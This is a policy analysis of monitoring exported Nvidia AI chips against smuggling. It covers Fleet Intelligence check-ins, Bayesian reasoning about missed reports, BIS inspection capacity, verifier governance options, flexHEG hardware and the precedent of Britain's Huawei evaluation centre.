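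Nvidia's December 2025 claim that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology" remains true in a narrow sense, because software on the server does the reporting and a GPU without that software reports nothing. But on newer chips the software relies on keys inside the hardware, so the distinction might not reassure a customer worried about tracking.

Customers can read the code of the agent that collects their data, but Nvidia runs the servers that store the data and has not explained how those servers calculate a chip's location. If Nvidia accused a neocloud of moving chips, the neocloud might have no way to check the location that led to the accusation.

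Nvidia's position has changed most on consent, because Reber had accepted monitoring only if it was optional. A neocloud can still refuse Fleet Intelligence, but it may lose its GPU supply or partner status. This makes its consent less free, and how much less depends on the penalty, which Nvidia has not announced. Losing partner status would be a nuisance for many companies, but losing access to new GPUs could put a neocloud out of business.

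Consent also depends on when Nvidia asks for it. A company that knows about the condition before it buys can compare offers and decide whether to accept. A rule that covered existing machines would be harder to reconcile with Reber's post, because companies that bought their GPUs when the software was optional had no chance to weigh the condition before buying.

It is also unclear whose consent counts. Reber wrote of the "user's" knowledge and consent, but a neocloud that accepts the rule does so for its tenants, who use the GPUs. The agent reports how hard those GPUs are working. Some tenants will know about Fleet Intelligence because Nvidia offers it to them as well as to operators, but others may never have heard of it.

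Nvidia can fairly reply that a condition in its own contracts is different from a legal mandate. The rule applies to one group of customers, Nvidia can drop it if it causes trouble, and the data goes to Nvidia and the customer before any government sees it. But the bill is better for privacy, because a company could comply without sending any operating data, while Fleet Intelligence by default sends Nvidia the workload level and temperature of each GPU every minute.

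Reber's security argument still holds under the new rule because Nvidia hasn't added a way to control its chips remotely. His consent argument is now much weaker. Nvidia can still object to kill switches, hardware changes, and letting the government set the terms, but it would struggle to argue that compulsory reporting is wrong in itself.

The new rule could cause Nvidia the most trouble in China. The announcement covers non-US neoclouds, and CBS News mentions no exception for Chinese ones, some of which may own lawfully bought H20s or H200s. Fleet Intelligence supports both chips, although it can't attest them. Nvidia may not intend to apply the rule in China, where it has told regulators and customers that nobody can access its chips remotely. If it did, Chinese regulators could cite the rule instead of American proposals when asking whether Nvidia's chips could reveal their location.

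## How much tampering could the monitoring that remains detect?

Nvidia's new rule and Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act allow the same modest monitoring, in which chips check in and a verifier looks for wrong or missing reports. For a recent chip whose owner must report, this would probably reveal most tampering within a few weeks. But few AI chips outside the United States have to report, and smugglers can choose buyers who don't have to, so most diversion would still go unnoticed for now.

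### What each limit costs

Monitoring now has five limits. Some come from the objections, and others from the way data centres work.

| Limit | What the verifier loses | What the verifier can still notice |
|---|---|---|
| No remote disabling | No detection, but a diverted chip keeps working after the alarm | Altered firmware, missed check-ins and long-distance moves |
| No new hardware | Sensors that would record someone opening the chip, and signed identity on older chips | Altered firmware on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
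| Enrolment by contract | Every chip whose owner has no such contract | Tampering by customers who need Nvidia's goodwill |
| Unconnected sites | Regular check-ins | Losses that turn up in hand-carried reports or visits |
| Few data fields | Clues that would explain a silence | The silence itself |

The lack of new hardware matters most for older chips. Fleet Intelligence can't attest an H100, so a program on the server could keep reporting the serial number of an H100 that was removed months ago.

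On newer chips, an owner would have to extract the secret key and use it to answer from another machine. A short move, say from Singapore to southern Malaysia, would be easier to hide.

If chips report only a few data fields, the verifier has less evidence about why one has stopped reporting. Workload and temperature readings might show that an operator had moved work off a server and shut it down in an orderly way, which looks more like maintenance than a power cut. Owners have good reason to keep those readings private. They could instead notify the verifier of planned shutdowns, but the verifier would have to trust those notices.

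### What one missed check-in is worth

Suppose that chips check in once a week. Let p be the share of enrolled chips that someone has tampered with, m the chance that a tampered chip misses its check-in in a given week, and f the chance that an honest chip does. If a chip is silent, the chance that someone has tampered with it is

p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·f)

It works like the earlier calculation for false locations, with tampered chips that are silent divided by all silent chips.

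The numbers in this example are invented. A verifier monitors 100,000 chips, and smugglers have tampered with 100 of them, so p is 0.1%. Every tampered chip stops checking in (m = 1), and 2% of untampered chips miss their check-in each week (f = 2%). In one week, 100 tampered chips and 1,998 untampered ones fail to check in. The chance that any one of these chips was tampered with is 100 in 2,098, or 4.8%.

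Waiting helps a great deal if missing one weekly check-in doesn't change an honest chip's chance of missing the next. The chance that an honest chip misses three in a row is then 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. On average, fewer than one of the 99,900 honest chips would miss all three, so about 99% of the chips silent for three weeks would have been tampered with.

After a single miss, the probability that a silent chip has been tampered with depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If p is 0.5%, the ceiling that Nvidia drew from court cases, one silent chip in five would be tampered with. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website relays an allegation by Culper Research, a short-seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026, through both smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast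 Asia. If 20% of enrolled chips were diverted, 93% of silent chips would be diverted. Culper's figure is an allegation and covers more than smuggling, so it is best treated as an extreme case. After three independent misses, the probability is about 99% or higher for all three values of p, so the choice of p hardly matters.

The rate of honest misses, f, would be easier to measure, but nobody seems to have published it. CSIS's points about patchy connections and idle chips suggest that it could be high. If f were 10% instead of 2%, a chip silent for three weeks would have only an even chance of having been tampered with, and the verifier would need five misses to be 99% sure again. Nvidia could probably calculate f from its records, since Fleet Intelligence already logs when each server last reported.

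The formula measures how likely an alarm is to be correct, not how much of the tampering alarms detect. If half of the 100 smuggled chips kept sending convincing false reports, 98% of the chips silent for three weeks would still be tampered ones, but the 50 sending false reports would never set off an alarm.

### When a whole site goes quiet

Honest misses are often not independent, because chips in the same building share power and network cables. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 50 data centres with 2,000 chips each, and a flood cuts off one data centre, which has no tampered chips, for three weeks.

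| Misses in a row | Honest chips silent, no outage | Chance that a silent chip is a tampered one | Honest chips silent, one site flooded | Chance that a silent chip is a tampered one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,998 | 4.8% | 3,958 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 40 | 71% | 2,039 | 4.7% |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 99% | 2,001 | 4.8% |

When one site is flooded, an alarm after three misses is no better a sign of tampering than an alarm after one miss in a normal week. But the 2,000 extra alarms have a single cause, and a verifier could account for them all with one phone call. Verifiers should therefore group alarms by site before deciding what to investigate.

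Counting by site can also reveal a theft sooner. If all 100 tampered chips came from the same data centre, about 138 of its chips would be silent in the first week instead of the usual 40. Chips in one server tend to fail together, usually eight at a time, so the weekly count varies more. Even so, an honest site would have more than 100 silent chips in only about one week in 500. But if a smuggler took two chips from each of the 50 sites, no site's count would change much. The verifier would have to find those chips individually, by waiting for repeated misses.

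Some honest chips stay silent for months because they are spares or need repair. If 1% of honest chips were silent for these reasons, about 1,000 would remain silent however long the verifier waited, and the chance that a silent chip had been tampered with would never rise much above 9%. Operators could declare their spares in advance, and an inspector could count them.

More frequent check-ins would let misses accumulate faster, but each additional miss would be weaker evidence of tampering. Fleet Intelligence attests newer chips every 24 hours by default, so a chip could miss three check-ins in only three days. But a network fault on Monday often continues on Tuesday, so the second miss adds little information.

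A dishonest operator could also claim an outage to move chips. When the site reconnects, the verifier should compare the chips' serial numbers with those from before the outage. A site that never reconnects deserves the most suspicion, since the typical smuggling company imports a shipment and then disappears.

### Chips that never had to report

A missing report is informative only if the chip was supposed to report. An honest owner who has never installed the software sends no report in any week, just like a smuggler. In that case m and f are both 1, so the formula reduces to p and the verifier learns nothing.

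To interpret a missing report, the verifier therefore needs a list showing each chip's serial number, the company responsible for it and the date it must start reporting. Nvidia's requirement supplies part of such a list. As announced, it applies to non-US neoclouds, so a telecoms company, university or trading firm that buys GPUs abroad would seem to fall outside it. A smuggler could probably avoid it too by not describing a shell company as a neocloud.

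The Malaysian site Lowyat.NET reports in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* that Bloomberg recently found Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia that it didn't name. If that customer had no duty to report, Nvidia could not have inferred anything from its silence.

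Enrolling more chips would help more than improving the hardware. Let e be the share of diverted chips that had to report, and s the share of those chips whose diversion would show up in the reports. Monitoring would find e·s of all diverted chips. If e were 10% and s were 95%, it would find 9.5 of every 100. Perfect hardware would raise s to 100%, and monitoring would find 10. Raising e to 50% instead would let it find 47.5. These numbers are invented too, but s is probably high for newer chips because their keys are so hard to steal, and e is probably low because smugglers can avoid enrolling.

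Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 or more GPUs, some of which may be in the United States. There seems to be no reliable public count of AI chips outside the country, but several comparisons suggest that the enrolled GPUs are a small part of the total.

- In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Those two buyers alone could own 70,000.
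- At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and the rest of the server, 100,000 GPUs need 200 megawatts. Malaysia alone has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, though much of it runs ordinary computing.
- Megaspeed, the company under investigation for diversion, lost its lease at a Malaysian data centre in April 2026, and the landlord reassigned 68.4 megawatts, Tom's Hardware reports. At 2 kilowatts each, that would power about 34,000 GPUs.
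- Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Even if every enrolled GPU were worth three H100s, the enrolled fleet would come to less than half of that.

Nvidia could extend the duty to report through its sales contracts, but conditions on the Commerce Department's export approvals would be stronger. The department made its approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", though Pietsch's short report doesn't specify whether the chips themselves must report. *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (Legal 500, 2026) describes a new rule that requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and the department could also make check-ins a condition of those licences. A missed check-in could then breach export law, which is more serious than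 breaching Nvidia's terms.

A register would also have to cover chips in transit, since smugglers often divert them before anyone installs them. BIS could require each exported chip to make its first check-in by a set date, perhaps 60 days after delivery. Early on, this would produce many false alarms, because construction delays can leave servers in crates for months. If 20% of honest chips were late and 0.1% of all chips were diverted, only about one late chip in 200 would have been diverted. An inspector could settle many of these cases in one visit by confirming that the crates were there and checking their contents.

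### What can follow an alarm

The Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only, so nobody could use it to switch off a suspicious chip. The other possible responses put pressure on the chip's owner.

The verifier can begin by asking the operator what happened, which takes very little effort and would settle most cases. A repair order or a photograph would be some evidence of an innocent cause, but the operator's best response is to reconnect the chip so that it can sign a new report.

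If the operator doesn't answer, the verifier can set a deadline. Huizenga's text would allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before any duty to inform BIS applied. If the verifier waited for three missed weekly check-ins and then set a two-week deadline, an inspector could take up the case about five weeks after a chip stopped checking in. That would be too slow to stop a shipment as quick as those alleged in the Super Micro case. But prosecutors say that scheme went on for two years, so an alarm about an early batch could have stopped later ones.

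An inspection shows whether the chip is still in the building. BIS can send its own officers, and Nvidia also visits customers after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has sent field inspectors and telephoned customers to check that their businesses are genuine. Nvidia can make visits a condition of sale, but it has a commercial interest in not finding that a large customer has broken the rules.

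If the chips are missing, Nvidia can stop selling to the customer. A neocloud that depends on new GPUs would take this threat seriously, but a shell company that planned to buy once and disappear wouldn't. The threat might still worry the distributor that sold the shell company its servers. Nvidia hasn't said which of these steps it would take.

Nvidia can also withdraw technical support. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built with smuggled chips can't function without it, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). This is plausible for the largest systems, in which many servers work as a single machine and faults are frequent, but less plausible for a few ordinary servers, which keep computing without Nvidia's help. The Blackwell servers in Shanghai also suggest that Chinese buyers expect to manage without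 Nvidia's support.

The US government can impose harsher penalties. BIS can restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List, or temporarily ban them. Legal 500 reports that BIS may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by adding licence requirements or restricting imports. Measures against a whole country hurt many honest companies because of the conduct of a few, as does Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Better information about individual buyers might make such broad measures less necessary.

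A false alarm could do serious harm if a penalty followed too quickly. According to the findings in a U.S. House bill, failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake or deny them export privileges. A missed check-in is weaker evidence than a failed visit, so an inspector should normally visit before BIS penalises anyone.

None of these steps would bring back a chip that had already reached China. A kill switch might disable it, if its new owner couldn't block the command. Without one, detection mainly helps to identify the people responsible and prevent further shipments.

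### How many inspections are possible?

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product the agency controls, from firearms to aircraft parts, and the report doesn't list AI chips separately.

Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. According to the House bill's findings, there were only 11 of these officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that there were 25 when BIS submitted its fiscal year 2027 budget request, and that the agency wants more than 65. Each officer did between 65 and 150 checks a year, depending on whether there were 25 officers or 11. More than 65 officers working at that pace could do roughly 4,000 to 9,500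 a year.

These numbers make the choice of alarm rule important. In the invented example, a rule that flagged every miss would flag 2,098 chips a week, more than the number of checks BIS did in all of 2025. Grouping alarms by site and waiting for repeated misses would cut the work to at most 50 visits a year, one per site. If 2 million chips were spread across sites of the same size, there would be 1,000 sites, and visiting each once a year would take more than half of BIS's 2025 total. Real sites vary greatly in size, and spreading the same number of chips across many small sites would require more visits.

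Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that its investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Alarms from chips would help only if they were better than the leads investigators set aside to pursue them.

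The State Department's checks on buyers of American weapons, made through a programme called Blue Lantern, offer a rough comparison. Less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, and an unfavourable result doesn't necessarily mean diversion. By that standard, an alarm after two independent misses, which has a 71% chance of being correct in the invented example, would be a good reason to send an inspector. An inspector sent after only one miss would usually find no tampering.

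More money may not quickly produce more good inspections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term workforce plan. In a separate study of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS couldn't be reasonably sure that the International Trade Administration staff who carried out checks were qualified and impartial. These staff work for a Commerce agency that promotes American exports, and Nvidia's inspectors have a similar conflict of interest.

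### Sites that cannot connect

An air-gapped data centre can't answer a remote ping, so its chips are silent whether or not anyone has tampered with them. But a chip doesn't need an internet connection to sign a report. The operator could carry the messages by hand:

1. The verifier sends the operator a fresh random number for each chip and sets a deadline for the replies.
2. The operator takes the numbers into the site on a storage device.
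3. Each chip signs its number together with its firmware measurements.
4. The operator takes the signed files out and sends them to the verifier, which checks the signatures and looks for missing chips.

Hand-carried reports would reveal altered firmware and chips stolen without the operator's knowledge. They can't show where the chips are, because an operator who had secretly sent them to Shanghai could email the random numbers there and receive the signed replies within minutes, long before any practical deadline. The reports also don't work for H100s and other chips that Fleet Intelligence can't attest, unless some other software can obtain signed evidence from them.

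An inspector could add the missing location check by bringing a small trusted computer to the site and using it as a landmark server. If a chip signs and returns a fresh number within a millisecond, it is at most 100 km of fibre away. Dummy servers with copied labels would fail this test. The inspector could also look for hidden outside connections.

Where the chips can't sign anything, the inspector has to open servers and compare serial numbers. Checking a random sample saves time. If a share q of the chips is missing and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

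1 − (1 − q)^n

If 100 of a data centre's 2,000 chips are missing, q is 5%, and a sample of 60 would reveal the problem about 95% of the time. If only 20 were missing, the same sample would reveal it about 45% of the time. The inspector has to choose the sample, because an operator who chose it could avoid the empty slots.

The interval between checks determines how long a loss can go unnoticed. If inspectors visit once a year, a chip that disappears at a random time is missing for six months on average before anyone finds out. Monthly hand-carried reports would cut that to about two weeks for thefts that the operator doesn't know about. If the operator is involved, the delay still depends on how often inspectors visit.

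## Could monitoring be built that the objectors would accept?

The verifier, who judges the reports and sends the inspectors, would have some power over the companies and countries that hold the chips. Four parties would have to trust the verifier, and they worry about different things.

- The exporting state, here the United States, needs to know that a clean report means nobody has diverted the chip. It has reason to doubt any verifier that profits from clean reports.
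- The chipmaker wants to keep its customers and the secrets in its firmware.
- The owner wants to be sure that the monitor reveals nothing about its work and can't stop its machines. It also needs a way to contest a false accusation.
- The host state, where the data centre stands, doesn't want a foreign government supervising buildings on its territory.

Fleet Intelligence does little for Washington or the host state. Washington has to trust a company that earns money from the customers it is checking, and the host state receives no data.

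Researchers have mostly studied whether monitoring would work rather than whether anyone would accept it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements through hardware, covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Several design choices affect those problems, and most of them weaken detection.

### Code that anyone can rebuild

Nvidia publishes the source code of its agent, but an operator who installs the ready-made package has to trust that Nvidia compiled it from that code. A reproducible build would let operators check. Nvidia would publish the exact tools and settings it used, and anyone who compiled the code with them should get a package that matches the official one bit for bit. Any mismatch would be a reason to investigate.

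This addresses the fear of a hidden function in the agent, but not in the GPU's firmware or the software on Nvidia's servers, which both remain closed.

On newer chips, publishing the code barely weakens detection, because a report's security depends on a secret key, not secret software. On chips that the agent can't attest, such as the H100, a dishonest owner could edit the published code to send false reports. Closed code would slow such an owner down, but probably not for long.

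### Reports the owner can read before they leave

An owner who worries about spying may want to read every report before it goes out. This is easy for the daily attestation report, because an hour's delay does no harm. The chip would sign the report without encrypting it, and the owner would check that it contained only the published fields.

A signature can also carry hidden information. Many common signature schemes mix in a random number that the chip generates, and a dishonest manufacturer could use that number to leak a few bits at a time. Some schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, which closes this channel.

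Nobody can read a location reply before it is sent, since it has to return within milliseconds. The owner could instead run a filter that passes only messages of a fixed length and format, and read a log afterwards. The filter would make the location estimate less accurate, because each millisecond it adds to the round trip increases the radius of the chip's possible area by 100 km.

An owner who can read reports before they are sent can also withhold them. But the owner could already block reports by disconnecting the network, and a missing report still counts as a missed check-in.

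### A yes or no instead of a location

Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, the only question is whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. A verifier could answer that without telling Washington where the chip is. A server would calculate from the timings whether the chip could be in a forbidden country and report only the result.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) contains a version of this idea. Its method rejects any claimed location outside the overlap of the landmarks' circles, so it can show that a claim is false without giving an exact position. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of the timings, which makes any later change detectable. An owner could therefore send only the fingerprint and reveal the timings if accused.

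Such a verdict would address most of the concern about sensitive sites, since the US government would not have a list of their locations. It would not settle who runs the server that receives the timings.

Sending the verifier only a pass or a fail for each chip would make detection harder. The verifier couldn't tell that 2,000 silent chips were in the same flooded building, so it would have to treat them as 2,000 separate alarms. Giving each site a code number, without its address, would fix this. The verifier would also miss changes that stay within the limit, such as a reply time that doubles overnight.

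### Who runs the verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows the verifier to be either a government body or a third party. For exported chips there are at least five candidates, and each suits some parties better than others.

| Who runs the verifier | Who would be comfortable | Who would object, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nvidia, and owners who already send it data | Washington, because Nvidia would be judging its own customers |
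| BIS | Washington | Owners and host states, because a foreign government would hold the records |
| The host state | The host state and its privacy regulators | Washington, because the state could shield local companies |
| A neutral body | Possibly everyone | Anyone who doubts that it is neutral, and whoever has to pay for it |
| Several states, each with its own server | States that trust only their own checks | Owners, because more parties would hold their data |

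Running several verifiers would be relatively easy because anyone who has the chip's certificate can check its signature. Each server could send the chip its own random number and check the signed response independently.

The United States, the host state and a neutral body could each run a monitoring server, with a case going to an inspector when two of the three servers flagged a chip. No single operator could then hide a diversion or invent one. But Washington would have to accept being outvoted. It could still refuse an export licence based on its own server's reading, so the voting rule would protect a chip's owner only if the US government promised to follow it.

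All of these servers would depend on Nvidia, which issues the certificates and the reference values for the firmware. Nvidia, or a government able to give it orders, could certify a fake chip under a real chip's serial number and have the fake chip respond from Shenzhen. A public log of every certificate would expose the duplicate.

The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose might reduce this dependence, if they work beyond small tests. A neutral body could record each chip's fingerprint before its sale and later verify the chip's identity without relying on Nvidia's keys.

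### Landmark servers in the host country

A host state that dislikes American equipment on its soil could run the landmark servers itself. This would also suit countries whose laws require data to be kept within their borders. But a landmark's operator can lie, for example by reporting that a chip had answered a server in Kuala Lumpur in two milliseconds when the chip was in Beijing.

Landmarks in other countries can catch that lie. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 15 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away through fibre, which rules out mainland China. The United States could check chips in Malaysia without putting a server there, as long as Singapore or somebody else nearby ran one honestly. The method works less well near China's borders.

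Landmarks can also come from existing networks. Transformer reports that the demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud, which would save money but wouldn't reassure a government that distrusts American companies. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses public measurement networks, including RIPE Atlas, whose servers publish their coordinates. Of 169 servers that responded in its test, one gave an impossible result because its registered location was wrong, and comparison with the others exposed the error. Such comparison is a good defence against honest mistakes, but it would fail if one state controlled most of the servers being compared.

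### Inspectors in place of signals

Inspection suits an owner who refuses any outgoing connection. It may be worse than a ping for a host state, because a visiting American official is a more visible sign of foreign control. The official also sees more than a ping would reveal, such as the site's size and layout and perhaps its customers' names.

Mixed teams would help. For instance, Malaysian customs officers could open the servers that a BIS officer selects. Detection would be weaker during the long gaps between visits, which hand-carried reports would only partly fill.

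### Hardware that rivals could both trust

None of these choices changes the GPU itself, which a suspicious state would still have to accept from an American company. Some researchers want to solve this by adding a separate security processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to each AI chip. They call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The processor would check claims about how someone had used the chip, and could also verify the chip's approximate location.

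*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is about how rival states could come to trust such a device. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the report.

The quickest way is for states to review an existing design together. Aarne and Petrie doubt joint review would be enough for commercial security modules, because companies rush them to market and design them against weaker attackers. Open-source components would be better, but even a published design can contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Some suspect the NSA planted such weaknesses in two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

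States could instead design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. A partner who wanted to plant a flaw would have to explain why the flawed part was better than the alternatives. Joint design seems most useful for the enclosure, since engineers cannot prove mathematically that a physical barrier is sound.

States that can't cooperate even that far could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in the device. Every message would pass through both, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could use a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still work if security cost 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%. They don't detail how the two processors would fit together.

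If a mismatch locked the chip, either side could stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so both would have a kill switch. Monitoring would only require the device to report the mismatch.

The states would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest staff from each bloc on site, random assignment of chips to testing centres, and close examination of one finished device in 1,000. If someone slips n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

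1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is about 10% if 100 devices are compromised, 63% if 1,000 are, and 95% if 3,000 are. The examiners would still have to recognise the flaw.

FlexHEGs would address the fear of a chip backdoor more fully than open software does, but not soon. The Commerce Department couldn't require them under Huizenga's text, which rules out physical changes to hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an earlier part of the same project, acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security.

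### The centre that examined Huawei's code

Britain tried for a decade to gain confidence in equipment from Huawei, a company it didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Its engineers looked for flaws in equipment Huawei sold to British telephone companies.

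Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the centre examined. All permanent staff needed the clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The NCSC's chief executive chaired it and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Huawei was protected too, because its own security teams had to approve the building before it could hold the company's source code.

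In 2018 HCSEC finished 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the telephone companies. Its Oversight Board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, though the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

The HCSEC Oversight Board had more trouble confirming that the code the engineers read was the same as the code in the network. At first, Huawei couldn't compile the same source twice and get the same program. The board reported in 2018 that engineers had tried to fix this for four pilot products and had succeeded with one, so it could offer only limited assurance. By the end of 2020, a decade after the centre opened, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's standard.

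Even a perfect match would have left gaps. Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence but not the quality of its testing. In 2020, a year disrupted by the pandemic, the centre's 39 staff completed 24 product evaluations and five studies of whole networks.

An American export rule undermined the arrangement. In May 2020 the United States restricted transfers to Huawei of items made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that the rule might block Huawei from sending equipment and code to its own centre, because the centre belonged to a company on the US Entity List. In November Huawei moved the centre into a new company that wasn't on the list.

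That solved the legal problem but not the technical one. Huawei would have had to rebuild its products with unfamiliar parts or tools, and the NCSC thought it would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in them. In July 2020 the government ordered Huawei's removal from British 5G networks by 2027. According to *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the change had more to do with how US sanctions affected supply than with a new view of Huawei's security.

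The UK government ended the Huawei oversight board by June 2024 and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists filings from December 2025 by the company that holds the centre, so the centre may still be operating.

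### What a similar centre could do for Nvidia

A foreign government that distrusts Nvidia is in roughly the position Britain was in with Huawei. If Nvidia made its firmware code available for inspection in a secure building abroad, local engineers could look for a tracker or an off switch.

Nvidia's newer GPUs would make one part of the job easier because they sign a fingerprint of the firmware they are running. The engineers could compile the source, calculate the fingerprint it should produce, and compare that with the reports from chips in use, without visiting data centres. They would still have to trust the circuits that take the fingerprint. They would also have to repeat the work for each firmware update, or owners would be running code that nobody had checked.

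The export rules that disrupted the Banbury centre could also disrupt this one. Nvidia would probably need an American licence to show a Chinese laboratory the code for its most advanced chips, so the American government, which wanted the chips tracked, could stop others from examining how the tracking worked.

In January 2003 Microsoft launched the Government Security Program, which gave foreign governments controlled access to Windows source code. China joined within weeks. But in May 2014, after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American surveillance, China's central procurement office barred Windows 8 from new government computers. Microsoft opened another code-review centre in Beijing in 2016.

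The programme may have helped Microsoft keep customers in China for years, though nobody can say how many would have left without it. It didn't protect the company from a government that had become more suspicious of the United States and also wanted a Chinese operating system.

### Fear of spying and rejection of the rules

Some buyers fear that the monitoring agent might read their data, or that an American official might learn where their most sensitive servers are. Evidence that neither would happen can change their minds. Most commercial owners would probably be satisfied with code they can rebuild, reports they can read and a yes-or-no verdict, and some may accept fewer safeguards if approval comes faster. CSIS recommends voluntary verification that gives trusted companies easier access to American technology, which would leave officials fewer buyers to investigate.

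Some governments accept the purpose of the controls but don't want Washington to be the only judge. European governments seem to be in this position, and a verifier they helped run would address much of their concern. Malaysia might even gain from monitoring, because a copy of the check-ins would help its customs officers enforce its own export permits. These governments would still have to accept that the United States could punish a local company based on the results.

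A state that rejects the enforcement of American export rules objects even to accurate reports, because they would help Washington stop chips from reaching it. Publishing the monitor's code would not change that, and improving its accuracy would make it less acceptable. China's motives seem to be mixed, but its April 2026 decree targets enforcement, not spying.

One way to tell the two complaints apart is to ask whether the objector would accept the same monitor if a body it trusted ran it. A European hospital probably would. China might accept a verifier that it ran itself for chips on its territory, but that verifier could give a smuggled chip a clean report, which would make the verifier useless to the United States.

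Research on agreements between rival states assumes that both sides have accepted a rule and want proof that the other is keeping it, so it doesn't remove this conflict. Under the Chip Security Act, China would be subject to checks but would never carry any out, because Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States. Beijing might see more value in a treaty that also let Chinese inspectors verify American data centres, but the American bills don't offer that.
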